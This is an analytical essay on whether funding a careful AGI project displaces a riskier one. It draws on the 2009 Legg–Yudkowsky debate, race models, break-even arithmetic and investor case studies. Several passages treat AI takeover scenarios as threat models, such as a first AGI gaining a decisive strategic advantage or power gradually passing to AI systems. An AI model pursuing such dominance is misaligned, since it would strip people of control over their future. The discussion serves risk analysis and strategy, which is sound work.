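# Does funding a safer AGI project replace a riskier one, or only add to the field?

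## The question, and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Some people who fear that AGI could cause a catastrophe still fund attempts to build it, because they expect someone to succeed and would rather it be someone careful. Whether their money does any good depends on whether it keeps a more careless project from starting or only adds another developer to the field.

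Suppose a team that wants to build AGI asks a funder for a few million dollars a year. Its members worry about what AGI might do, and they have a plan for testing it before they let anyone use it. A second group has a design put together from whatever parts happened to work, no real safety plan, and no firm funding yet. If the funder turns the careful team away, its engineers may move to the second group, and so may investors who wanted a stake in an AGI project. But the second group may never raise enough to begin, or it may begin whatever the funder does, because its founder is rich. The funder sees only the careful team's application and has to guess which of these would happen.

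The careful team is the safer project, and the hacked-together one is the riskier project. "Safer" means less likely to cause a catastrophe, though the chance may still be high. A catastrophe is an outcome on the scale of human extinction, or of people permanently losing control over their own future. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the funder had not paid. Displacement means that the riskier project does not start because the safer one got the money. Addition means that the safer project gets the money and no other project disappears.

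Funding a safer project only adds to the field if it doesn't prevent a riskier one. This can happen because the riskier project was never going to start, in which case the funder has created a project where there would have been none, or because it was going to start anyway, in which case there are now two. A funder may feel much better about the second case, and may be right to if the safer project is likely to finish first.

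In *What would it take to move rapidly*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) described the smallest team he thought he would need to make fast progress on OpenCog, his own AGI project, and remarked that his answer had hardly changed in five years. Without new funding, his company, Novamente LLC, could still pay for a little OpenCog work out of its commercial applications, and he expected to keep making progress. If a funder had turned him down, OpenCog would have continued more slowly, so a funder who hoped to displace him would have had to ask how fast he would work as well as whether he would continue.

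### The disagreement of 2009

An early version of the funder's problem came up in an argument about how anyone who took the danger of AGI seriously should go about building it. On one side was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines clever enough to improve themselves soon become far more intelligent than humans. On the other side was Shane Legg, an AI researcher who went on to co-found DeepMind in 2010.

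In a 2009 post on his personal blog, Legg wrote that, from the outside, the Institute seemed to think designing AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, working towards a provably correct system, had any hope of producing something safe. He thought this was a bet on a single, heavily handicapped horse that would almost certainly lose.

He proposed a parent organisation that would work rather like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that failed to make progress, and take on new teams with new ideas. General safety work would continue in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would focus on making that team's design as safe as it could.

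Legg and the Institute both expected trouble, but they disagreed about what to fund. On 31 October of the same year, Legg gave a talk in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported that it ended on a slide entitled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". The word "nightmare" in the report's title is Wood's.

Legg himself said that his account of the Institute was an outsider's impression, and the Institute's own people put things somewhat differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, had addressed the objection about rivals the year before, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He attributed to other AGI researchers the argument that if you delay to work on safety, projects that ignore safety will beat you to AGI. He used to say such things too, but stopped when he looked back at his own early designs and decided that they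 would have killed him if they had worked at all. He argued that a project can be the best of all the available candidates and still kill everyone. He wrote that only one resolution could have saved him in his earlier ignorance: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

That is a rule about when to build. It doesn't require a single builder and includes nothing about central coordination. But it counts against funding a project on the grounds that it is *safer*, because in Yudkowsky's view, comparing a project with its competitors reveals very little about whether you will survive.

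A critical comment under the essay is probably by Shane Legg, since a reply addresses its writer by that name. The commenter gives two objections to solving the safety problem before building an AGI. The first is that someone who works on safety without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. The second is that the safety problem will probably take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI will take to build, so whoever insists on solving safety first is unlikely to finish first. The reply was that speed is worthless to a team whose plan does not lead to a good outcome, because beating a dangerous rival only helps if you have something better to build instead. Another reader wondered whether, if Yudkowsky finished the theory while someone else was finishing an AGI, the theory could be at least partly built into that AGI.

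The plan for Legg's parent organisation depends on something like that last suggestion being true, because it leaves most of the safety work on any particular design until the design is already making progress. That would be disastrous if safety can't be added late, and Yudkowsky thought it couldn't be. In a conversation of October 2013, which Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he said that he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world and handing over results that would make it safe. He thought the developers would need to have worked with the right level of concern from the start. He was willing to believe that individual pieces of a large system could be used in a friendly AI (his term for an AGI whose goals are reliably good for people), but not that anyone could add such goals to a whole architecture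 developed without them.

Luke Muehlhauser, who spoke for MIRI alongside him, added that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. A kluge is cobbled together from ill-matched parts, so this roughly matches the riskier of the funder's two options.

Jacob Steinhardt, who was there to question MIRI's strategy, did not accept that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical safety work people do beforehand, the later in a project they can add it. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the developers early. The conversation did not settle whether Steinhardt was right, but if he was, Legg's plan was workable provided that the background research was good enough, and the amount of money going into that research mattered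 as much as the choice of team.

The same conversation suggests that Legg had overstated two parts of the Institute's position, or that the position had softened in four years. Yudkowsky said that the safe project did not have to be "in MIRI's basement"; it could be anyone's, if they showed enough concern. Muehlhauser said the builders would prove certain properties, test other parts statistically, and add redundant hardware, which falls short of a complete proof of correctness. Yudkowsky doubted, though, that statistical testing alone could give even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a research plan that a blogger copied from the Institute's website in April 2011, also included building on existing outside projects that were short of funds, so the Institute does not seem to have trusted only its own design.

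Other evidence from those years is closer to Legg's description. Karnofsky (2011), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff that February and wrote up the conversation from notes. They told him that their ultimate mission was to see a friendly AI built before an unfriendly one, so publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI could work directly against it. They were laying the groundwork for their own project, which they thought might one day cost several million dollars a year, when the whole organisation ran on about half a million. Goertzel, an advisor to the Institute who disagreed with it, summarised its view more harshly in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). As he understood it, anyone who built advanced AGI, himself included, would probably end the human race. A former visiting fellow also recalled, in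 a discussion of *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, being told that the people in charge considered practical experiments too unsafe, though this is hearsay.

Judging by these sources, Legg was roughly right about what the Institute feared and the order in which it wanted the work done. He seems less accurate in claiming that it would accept only one central effort.

On Legg's view, it made sense for a funder to pay for several teams, even ones with no worked-out answer on safety, so that it would have influence when one of them succeeded, but on Yudkowsky's view each of those teams added another chance of disaster. Legg's scheme, however, would not by itself have displaced any other team. It would have given the parent organisation influence over teams that would have found investors anyway, and created any that would not. A team that the parent organisation dropped would still have its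 code and staff, and could seek other funding.

MIRI's leaders have since moved further from the idea that choosing the right builder helps. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI researchers understand so little of what they are making that it does not matter whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence. If that is true, there is no safer project to fund and little reason to ask about displacement. The funder's choice matters only to people who think a builder's care makes some difference.

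### Why "someone will build it anyway" does not settle the matter

People who think funding a safer AGI project replaces a riskier one usually start with the same argument. In a version that the blogger Scott Alexander collected, and that AI Impacts repeated in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, criticism from people worried about safety will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and the reckless ones will then reach AGI first. The funder's version is that AGI is coming whether or not the careful team gets the money, so the careful team might as well have it.

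The claim that "someone will build it anyway" is ambiguous. It can mean that, among all the people who might try to build AGI, now or later, at least one will succeed. It can also mean that a given project, with a particular founder and particular backers, would start whether or not the funder paid for its rival. The first claim can easily be true while the second is false, just as a growing town will get another supermarket sooner or later even if no chain has signed a lease yet.

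An old survey provides some evidence on the general claim. Baum and colleagues asked 21 people who attended the AGI-09 conference, held in the year of Legg's post, when AI would converse well enough to pass for a person (the Turing test). According to AI Impacts' summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers were 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding, the participants changed their predictions by only a few years, though a typing error led some of them to read $1 billion.

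These are guesses from twenty-one people at an AGI conference, a small and self-selected group. Still, if they were anywhere near right, a few million dollars from one funder would hardly change when someone first builds AGI. But the funder still can't tell from this whether a particular hacked-together project will start next spring. "Would have started anyway" can also be read loosely enough to include a project that would have started ten years later without the funder's intervention, and that delay would have left a long time to work on safety.

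The argument has a further weakness, which its users don't always notice. If the stronger claim is true and the riskier project will start no matter what the funder does, then paying for the safer project only adds another project to the field. The more confident a funder is that the careless developers can't be stopped, the less the funder can claim to be replacing them.

Such a funder can still claim that the safer project might build AGI first, and that this might be enough. That is a respectable argument, but it is a different one and needs its own support. Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave a reason to doubt it in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. Discussing attempts to confine a powerful AI, they pointed out that if one team builds such a system and holds it safely, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious. In that case, the careful team's success gives the world some time,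 but the riskier project still arrives later and is just as dangerous.

So a funder who wants to know what the money will do has to answer five questions about the particular case.

1. Would the riskier project have started if the funder had not paid for the safer one?
2. If so, does the funding actually stop it, by taking the investors, staff or computing power that it needed?
3. How do rival developers respond to the new entrant, in how fast they work and how much care they take?
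4. Does the safety margin, the difference in risk between the safer project and the riskier one, last until the safer project is close to AGI?
5. How many other funders are acting on the same reasoning, each of them paying for a safer project of their own?

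## The arithmetic of replacing and adding

A funder can roughly estimate the answers to the first two of these questions, whether the riskier project would have started and whether the money stops it, and calculate how likely displacement must be for the funding to lower the total risk. This threshold depends heavily on whether only the first AGI can cause a catastrophe or every AGI can.

Suppose two AGI projects already exist, each with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The hacked-together newcomer would have a 30 per cent chance (u), and the careful one a 10 per cent chance (s). These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. Assume too that all the projects would eventually reach AGI, and that the existing two carry on as before whichever newcomer joins them. In practice they might hurry or cut corners in response, which would change every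 result.

### If only the first AGI matters

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race that ends when one team wins. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. A losing team can't cause the disaster in this model because, as a footnote explains, a team that reaches a disastrous AI sooner by taking fewer precautions counts as the winner.

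First-arrival risk here is the sum of each project's chance of winning multiplied by its risk. When every project has the same chance of winning, this is the average of their risks. With the riskier newcomer in the field, the average is (20 + 20 + 30)/3, or 23.3 per cent. If the funder's money replaces the newcomer with the safer project, it is (20 + 20 + 10)/3, or 16.7 per cent. If the money only adds the safer project, it is (20 + 20 + 30 + 10)/4, or 20 per cent.

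So displacement lowers the risk twice as much as addition here, but addition still helps, because the safer project takes some of the chance of winning from more dangerous ones. When a project with risk s joins n others on equal terms, the average risk changes by (s − old average)/(n + 1), so any entrant safer than the field's average lowers it. This is a very low standard. A newcomer at 22 per cent would be riskier than two of the existing projects, yet it would still lower the average from 23.3 to 23 per cent. Yudkowsky's complaint that a project can beat all the other candidates and still kill everyone applies to such an entrant.

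Assuming equal chances also favours the careful team, since safety work takes time. Armstrong and colleagues built this into their scoring rule. If safety is 0.8 for the existing projects, 0.7 for the riskier newcomer and 0.9 for the safer one, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their rule gives the riskier project a 38 per cent chance of winning in a field of four and the safer one only 14 per cent. Adding the safer project lowers the risk only from 24.3 to 22.4 per cent. Replacing the riskier project with it lowers the risk to 17.6 per cent, but mostly by removing a fast and careless competitor, and the careful team is still the least likely of the three to win.

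The effect also depends on which project would have finished first without the funding. If the safer project mostly beats an even safer one, with a risk of 5 per cent, then funding it raises the overall risk, even though it is safer than the field's average.

### If every project can cause a catastrophe

Now suppose that the first AGI doesn't end the race. The other projects finish too, and any of them can cause a catastrophe. The world then has to get through every project unharmed, and the chance of that is the product of the separate chances:

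cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

where each r is one project's risk. For the two existing projects and the riskier newcomer, this is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7), or 55.2 per cent.

| Projects in the field | First-arrival risk (equal chances) | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| The existing two | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| The existing two and the riskier newcomer | 23.3% | 55.2% |
| The existing two and the safer project | 16.7% | 42.4% |
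| The existing two and both newcomers | 20.0% | 59.7% |

Displacement takes 12.8 points off the total risk, even more than before. But addition now raises the risk by 4.5 points, from 55.2 to 59.7 per cent. No project can lower cumulative risk just by joining the field, however careful it is, because even a project with no risk of its own would leave the total unchanged.

If the riskier project was never going to start, funding the safer one raises the risk by 6.4 points, from 36 to 42.4 per cent. The rise is smaller if the riskier project starts anyway, because the safer project can only ruin a future that the others have not already ruined, and there are fewer of those when the field is more dangerous.

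Multiplying the chances together assumes that the projects' dangers are independent, and they may not be. Suppose that every project's outcome depends on one unknown, how hard it is to make an AGI safe. If the problem is easy, every project succeeds, and the harder it is, the more careful a project must be to avoid failure. The total risk is then the risk of the least careful project, which is 30 per cent with the riskier newcomer, whether or not the safer project joins it, and 20 per cent if the safer project displaces it. Addition therefore does neither harm nor good in this case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise raises the possibility that the least cautious actor determines the outcome. The truth is probably somewhere between full independence and a single shared unknown, so 4.5 points is a high estimate of the harm from addition in this example.

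The multiplication also gives the wrong answer if a funder applies it to everyone who claims to be building AGI. The same article cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, disaster would be practically certain whatever the funder did. But most of those programmes will never build an AGI. For a real project, r has to be the chance that it builds one multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. A careful team that is unlikely to succeed therefore adds very little risk.

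### How likely displacement has to be

Take a funder who worries about cumulative risk and is certain that the riskier project would otherwise start. Let q be the chance that the funding stops it. Without the funding, the world gets past the newcomer with probability 1 − u. With the funding, it has to get past the safer project, which it does with probability 1 − s, and also past whatever is left of the danger from the riskier one, which is now (1 − q)u. The funding leaves the total unchanged when

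(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − q)u] = 1 − u

and solving this for q gives

q = [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [u/(1 − u)]

Funding the safer project lowers the total risk if its chance of replacing the riskier one is greater than its odds of catastrophe divided by the riskier project's odds, and raises the total risk if that chance is smaller. If the safer project has a 10 per cent risk (odds of 1 to 9) and the riskier one has a 30 per cent risk (odds of 3 to 7), the break-even chance is 26 per cent.

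The existing projects multiply both sides by the same 0.64, so they cancel out. A funder who accepts the independence assumption can therefore ignore how many there are and how dangerous they are when deciding whether the funding helps. They still affect how much it helps, because an extra project makes less difference if several others will probably destroy the world anyway.

The result depends heavily on how risky the funder thinks the careful team is. If the team's risk is 5 per cent, funding it breaks even at a 12 per cent chance of displacement, but if the risk is 20 per cent, the chance must be 58 per cent. So a funder who puts the team's risk at 10 per cent when it is really 20, and who sees a one in three chance of displacement, will fund the team and raise the expected risk. If, as MIRI's leaders now think, it makes no difference who builds AGI, then s equals u and the funding breaks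 even only if displacement is certain.

Most funders won't be certain that the riskier project would start. Let p be the chance that it would, and let q now be the chance that the funding stops it if so. Without the funding, the newcomer's contribution to the danger is pu. With it, what remains is p(1 − q)u, plus the safer project. Setting the two cases equal as before gives

pq = (1 − pu) × s / [(1 − s)u]

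On the left, pq is the chance of displacement, meaning the overall chance that the money prevents a project that would otherwise have existed. For the funder who thinks the riskier project has an even chance of starting, pq has to be 31 per cent. Since there is a riskier project to stop in only half of the possible cases, q has to be 63 per cent.

| Chance that the riskier project would start (p) | Chance of stopping it needed to break even (q) |
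|---|---|
| 100% | 26% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 40% | 81% |
| 33⅓% | 100% |
| Lower | Not possible |

The cut-off of one third is s/u, the safer project's 10 per cent risk divided by the riskier project's 30 per cent. If the riskier project has a one in three chance of starting, its overall risk is 10 per cent, the same as that of a safer project that is certain to go ahead. If the riskier project is less likely than that to start, the funder should not fund the safer one, even if the money would be certain to stop the riskier project.

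When one of the two chances is high, the other tends to be low. If the riskier project has a rich founder, p may be 95 per cent, but the funder's money will hardly affect him, so q may be only 5 per cent. If its founders are quarrelling and have no money, the safer team might easily hire them all away, but they would probably never have started. With p at 30 per cent, even a q of 90 per cent is too low. The promising case is a riskier project that is likely to start but depends on the same people or money as the safer one. If p is 70 per cent, the funder needs a q of 42 per cent, which doesn't sound absurd if both teams are seeking money from the same two investors.

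In the running example, the safer project lowers the average risk even if it can't displace a riskier one, so a funder who worries only about first-arrival risk doesn't need it to displace anything.

### Which dangers fit which calculation

First-arrival risk is the right measure if the first AGI determines what happens afterwards. It might take over and prevent anyone else from building one, or the people who control it might use it to stop every other project. To do that, they would need what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

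Many formal models assume that only the winner's care affects the risk of catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and a country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85 per cent of the time, however careful the loser was. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) pointed out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the model of Armstrong and colleagues can also cover disasters from which society recovers, as long as they hurt every firm equally. Their example is a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would also end the race, but without anyone becoming dominant.

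In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), one developer wins the whole prize, and if its AGI turns out badly, the losers suffer just as much as the winner. But the losers could still finish their own AGI a few months later, so a winner-takes-all prize isn't enough to show that only the winner's risk counts.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the first AGI would settle the outcome. A very advanced system might dominate rivals who had only today's AI, but not necessarily rivals who were one step behind. Keeping a long lead would be hard, because well-resourced states can steal a finished model, and a rival who feared being left behind might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centre. The paper also argues that the dangers would continue after the first AGI. That system might be harmless but a more powerful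 successor harmful, or a developer might prevent misuse for years and then fail.

Their list of dangers includes some that have little to do with whether an AGI obeys its developers, such as malicious use, preventive war between states, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do as their owners ask. A project that is unusually good at making its AGI obedient may be no better than its competitors at avoiding these dangers. In that case, the funder should choose s to cover all the dangers, and the safety margin will be smaller than the team's technical record suggests.

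Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats the danger as cumulative. Each lab has a hazard, a monthly rate of catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. The labs' hazards add up over time to a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), another form of the product formula. When Gan holds each lab's frontier hazard fixed, the total risk rises with the number of labs in every case calculated, from one lab to five, even though the labs sometimes slow down as more join. Gan describes this as a numerical result, not a general theorem. In the baseline version, though, Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so a new lab adds no danger unless it makes the others go faster. The baseline may be more accurate where a newcomer only takes over work that the others would have done.

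A funder can also assume something between the two extremes. Suppose the projects finish in random order, and each safe finish has some chance of ending the race for good, perhaps because that project stops the others or persuades governments to. If that chance is 100 per cent, only first-arrival risk matters, and if it is zero, the risk is fully cumulative. In the running example, with the riskier project certain to start and no displacement, adding the safer project leaves the overall risk unchanged when the chance is about 20 per cent.

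That is lower than one might expect, and it makes the case for addition stronger than the cumulative figures suggest. But this assumes the careful team is as fast as everyone else. A safer project that always finishes last can't protect anyone from the projects ahead of it, and if the race is still going when it finishes, it adds its own 10 per cent risk. Adding such a project therefore does harm unless the race is certain to have ended by then. So a funder who expects no displacement is betting that the careful team will finish early and then stop the others, which is much more ambitious than building AGI carefully.

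### When the riskier project is only delayed or shrunk

Funding a safer rival will often weaken a riskier project without ending it. Goertzel expected OpenCog to continue more slowly without new money, and a founder who loses two engineers to the safer project will probably hire two others.

If the riskier project becomes less dangerous because it shrinks, the funder can treat this as partial displacement. Under cumulative risk, the funding breaks even if it cuts the riskier project's risk from 30 to 22 per cent. This relative cut of 26 per cent is the same figure as before, because a guaranteed cut of about a quarter in the danger is worth as much as a one in four chance of removing it altogether. But a project that loses a quarter of its staff doesn't necessarily become a quarter less dangerous. The staff most likely to leave for a safer project are those worried about safety, and the risk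 might rise without them.

A project with half the resources takes less than twice as long. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab that puts half of its computing power into research takes 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of machine-learning systems to AI that surpasses top human experts. With half that share, it takes 22.1 months. The available computing power doubles every six months, so the slower lab has more of it at each later stage than the faster lab had.

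The value of such a delay again depends on the kind of danger. Under first-arrival risk, a delayed project is less likely to win. If the riskier newcomer's chance of finishing first drops from one in four to one in ten, and the other three projects share the chance it loses, the total risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent. Under cumulative risk, the delayed project still adds its risk when it arrives, so delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime.

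In Gan's model, delay helps by allowing time for safety research, which makes every later system less dangerous. When three labs race at full speed, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by 0.083, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to a little under 73 per cent. Without safety learning, delay has no benefit and only exposes the labs for longer to the danger of the systems they already have.

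In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research cuts later hazards by about 8 per cent. At that rate, the funding in the running example would break even if it delayed the riskier newcomer by only four months. This result is rough, because Gan does not offer the scenario's numbers as estimates. It also holds only if the riskier project learns from other people's safety research, which founders who began without a safety plan may not do. If they ignore that research, a four-month delay achieves nothing, although a ten-year delay might still give someone time to stop them.

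### If the funding brings AGI forward

An extra project may also bring AGI sooner. Suppose that every project has the same small chance of success each month, and that one working alone would take twelve years on average. The first success comes after four years on average with three projects, and after three years with four. Adding a fourth project therefore brings AGI forward by a year, while replacing one of the three leaves the date unchanged. If the riskier project was never going to start, the funder turns two projects into three and brings the date forward by two years, from six to four.

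Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why AGI is likely to be more dangerous if it arrives earlier. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or use it for safety work, before the next replaces it. They therefore know less when each new level of capability arrives.

A little of this would cancel addition's advantage under first-arrival risk. In the example, adding the safer project lowers the risk from 23.3 to 20 per cent. If the lost year makes every project's AGI one sixth more dangerous, the risk goes back up to 23.3 per cent.

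The usual reply is that safety research makes most of its progress on powerful systems, so slowing AI down also slows the research that would make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as part of the case for racing. They concede that advanced systems might help, but answer that much of the necessary work is social. Legislatures need time to pass laws and rival governments to reach agreements, and a better AI system does not speed this up much.

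If the 2009 survey is accurate, the example exaggerates how much one small team can change when AGI arrives. But such a small team is also very unlikely to finish first, so the benefit of funding it shrinks along with the harm.

### The best other use of the money

All these calculations compare funding the safer project with not spending the money. But a funder who turns the careful team away can spend the several million dollars on something else that lowers the risk. Funding the team has to lower the risk by more than the best alternative would, which can be much harder than breaking even.

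If the same money, spent on safety research that anyone can use, cut every project's risk by a tenth, the existing projects would each have a risk of 18 per cent and the riskier newcomer 27 per cent. Cumulative risk would fall from 55.2 to 50.9 per cent without displacing any project. To do as well, funding the safer project would need a 51 per cent chance of stopping the riskier one, up from 26 per cent. If the riskier project has only an even chance of starting, funding the safer one can't match the research even if it is certain to stop the riskier one.

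Cutting everybody's risk by a tenth is a lot to expect from a few million dollars. If the research would cut the risks by only a hundredth, the required chance of displacement is 28 per cent, hardly different from before. So the comparison depends on how much good extra safety research does and on whether AGI developers can use the results. Safety research is a strong alternative for a funder who agrees with Steinhardt that developers can add safety late, but a weaker one for a funder who agrees with Yudkowsky.

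The funder could also offer the riskier team money for a proper safety plan. If the founders accepted and their risk fell from 30 to 20 per cent, this would be worth as much as a 63 per cent chance of displacing them. But the money might also enable them to start. If it raised their chance of starting from 50 to 100 per cent, cumulative risk would rise from 45.6 to 48.8 per cent.

A donor could also work for an agreement that covers every developer. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms have less reason to cut corners on safety. In their model, the right clause can bring complete safety and leave all the firms better off if every firm signs before a clear leader emerges. Real firms may not sign, and a small donor may have little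 influence over whether they do.

The counterfactual question also applies to these alternatives. If another donor would have paid for the safety research anyway, funding it mainly frees that donor's money, and the value of the grant then depends on what that donor does with the money.

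## What the money displaces: investors, staff, compute or a whole project

The break-even formula includes the chance that funding the careful team stops the riskier project. A funder can estimate that chance only by tracing what the money does. The money may replace another investor's money in the same team, pay for engineers or computers that the riskier project would otherwise have used, or lead the riskier project's founders to give up the idea.

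People speak of "displacing" investors, staff, compute or a whole project, but only displacing a whole project removes one from the field. Economists call it crowding out when money or people from one source take the place of money or people from another. Crowding out removes the riskier project only if it deprives that project of something it needs and can't get elsewhere.

### Another investor's money

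Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune when he sold Skype in 2009, invested in AI labs to crowd out other investors. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in an April 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, and he later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had started partly over worries about safety.

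Suppose a lab wants to raise a certain sum and Tallinn supplies part of it. An investor who doesn't care about safety then gets a smaller stake, or none. As a part-owner, Tallinn tries to persuade the lab to be careful, and if he succeeds, that lab becomes safer. But no other lab has lost anything it needed, so his investment doesn't affect whether the riskier project starts.

Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed" because the labs worried about the danger in private but avoided, in public, any step that would address it. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Anthropic's Jack Clark said that the company doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn was complaining about his limited influence over the labs, and his funding may still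 have kept out a good deal of money from investors who didn't care about safety. He still thought Anthropic far more safety-conscious than the other labs he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems.

Tallinn was ambivalent about Anthropic from the beginning. He said it was good to have a lab focused on safety, but "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. That worry assumes his money helped create the lab. The usual reply is that Anthropic could have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capital firms anyway. Tallinn has since made a similar argument, saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds.

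If the reply is right, the lab and its rivals would all have existed without him, so his money neither added a lab to the field nor prevented one. Any difference he made was inside the company.

The reply is convincing for the later funding rounds. Anthropic's first round valued it at about $1 billion, and in September 2025 it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. No single safety-minded investor decides whether a company like that gets funded. I find the reply less convincing for the first round, because investors known for worrying about AI may have given the new lab a credibility that helped it recruit. Tallinn thinks this is plausible but isn't sure. At least one person declined Anthropic's invitation to invest because he didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea.

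The strategy also has a gap unrelated to Anthropic. An investor who is displaced from the careful lab keeps the money and may put it into a riskier one.

Suppose that two investors who are indifferent to safety have $3 million each. A careful team needs $3 million to start, and a riskier, hacked-together project needs $6 million. If the careful team raises its money from one of the investors, the riskier project can get only $3 million and doesn't start. If a safety-minded funder pays for the careful team instead, it displaces that investor's money, as it intended, but the riskier project can then raise its $6 million from the two investors.

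A funder should want the careful team to take as much money as it can use from investors who are indifferent between the two projects. If the team could make good use of $6 million, the funder might offer $3 million on condition that one of these investors matches it. The riskier project would then be $3 million short. But this only works while investors' money is scarce. If twenty other investors would like a stake in an AGI project, the riskier project can still start with money from them.

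Tallinn also has a defence that doesn't depend on displacing any project. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so that the profits don't go to someone indifferent to safety. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He admits that the policy works badly if AGI comes soon, because shares in a private company are hard to sell, and that it looks worse if like-minded investors all follow it. The policy also gives a funder who worries about fast AI progress a large financial interest in that progress.

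### What economists have found about responsible investors

Investors who want companies to pollute less have the same problem, and economists have studied their case more closely. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, an investment meant to create social value must provide capital more cheaply than commercial markets would. If the careful team can get the same money on the same terms elsewhere, the funder has not changed what the team can do.

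*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) models a single entrepreneur who can produce something in a clean or a dirty way. Both ways bring in the same revenue, but clean production costs more to set up, so dirty production is more profitable. Clean production is better for society once the harm to everyone else is counted. The entrepreneur doesn't have enough money to produce at full scale. Investors who care only about returns have plenty, and will fund either method on competitive terms, up to a limit that keeps the entrepreneur's own stake large enough to make her work hard.

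If a socially responsible fund counts only the harm done by firms it owns, which Oehmke and Opp call a narrow mandate, it will buy firms that would have been clean anyway. It loses no money, but it changes nothing, because other investors fund the dirty firms. Under what they call an impact mandate, the fund compares the harm with what would have happened if it had not invested, so it is willing to pay a dirty firm to become clean.

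Suppose dirty production would earn $10 million and do $12 million of harm, while clean production at the same scale would earn $8 million and do $2 million of harm. An entrepreneur who cares only about money will switch to clean production if somebody makes up the $2 million difference. That payment prevents $10 million of harm, but whoever makes it loses $2 million. Profit-seeking investors already offer the best terms on which they can break even, so a fund that also insists on breaking even can't offer better ones.

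In this model, a responsible investor who expects at least an ordinary return when investing has no effect on what firms do. Because the test uses expected returns, the large gains of Anthropic's early investors don't show that their money had no effect. Anthropic may have looked like a poor bet in 2021, and profit-seeking investors might have refused it, though nobody has shown that they would have.

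Oehmke and Opp also derive a way to rank firms when responsible money is scarce. Their "social profitability index" divides the fund's gain from reforming a firm, counting both the avoided harm and the financial loss, by the capital the fund must invest. The index is higher for entrepreneurs who care more about the harm they do, because they need less persuading, but it drops to zero once an entrepreneur cares enough to choose clean production without help.

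A careful team is the lowest priority for an AGI funder if it would raise the money anyway and be just as careful with it. The best prospects are founders who would take proper precautions if precautions cost them a little less, and they may well be working on the riskier project.

However, the model leaves out the hardest part of the AGI funder's problem. Its entrepreneur can choose only one method, so clean production always replaces dirty production, whereas funding a careful AGI team doesn't stop other teams from using riskier methods. In the model, everyone can also see which method the firm uses, so the fund can write it into a contract, but care in AI development is much harder to observe. Finally, when a clean firm in the model is short of money, the fund does best by helping it grow, because clean production is worth more than the harm it does. Helping an AGI project grow might do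 more expected harm than good if the larger project had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

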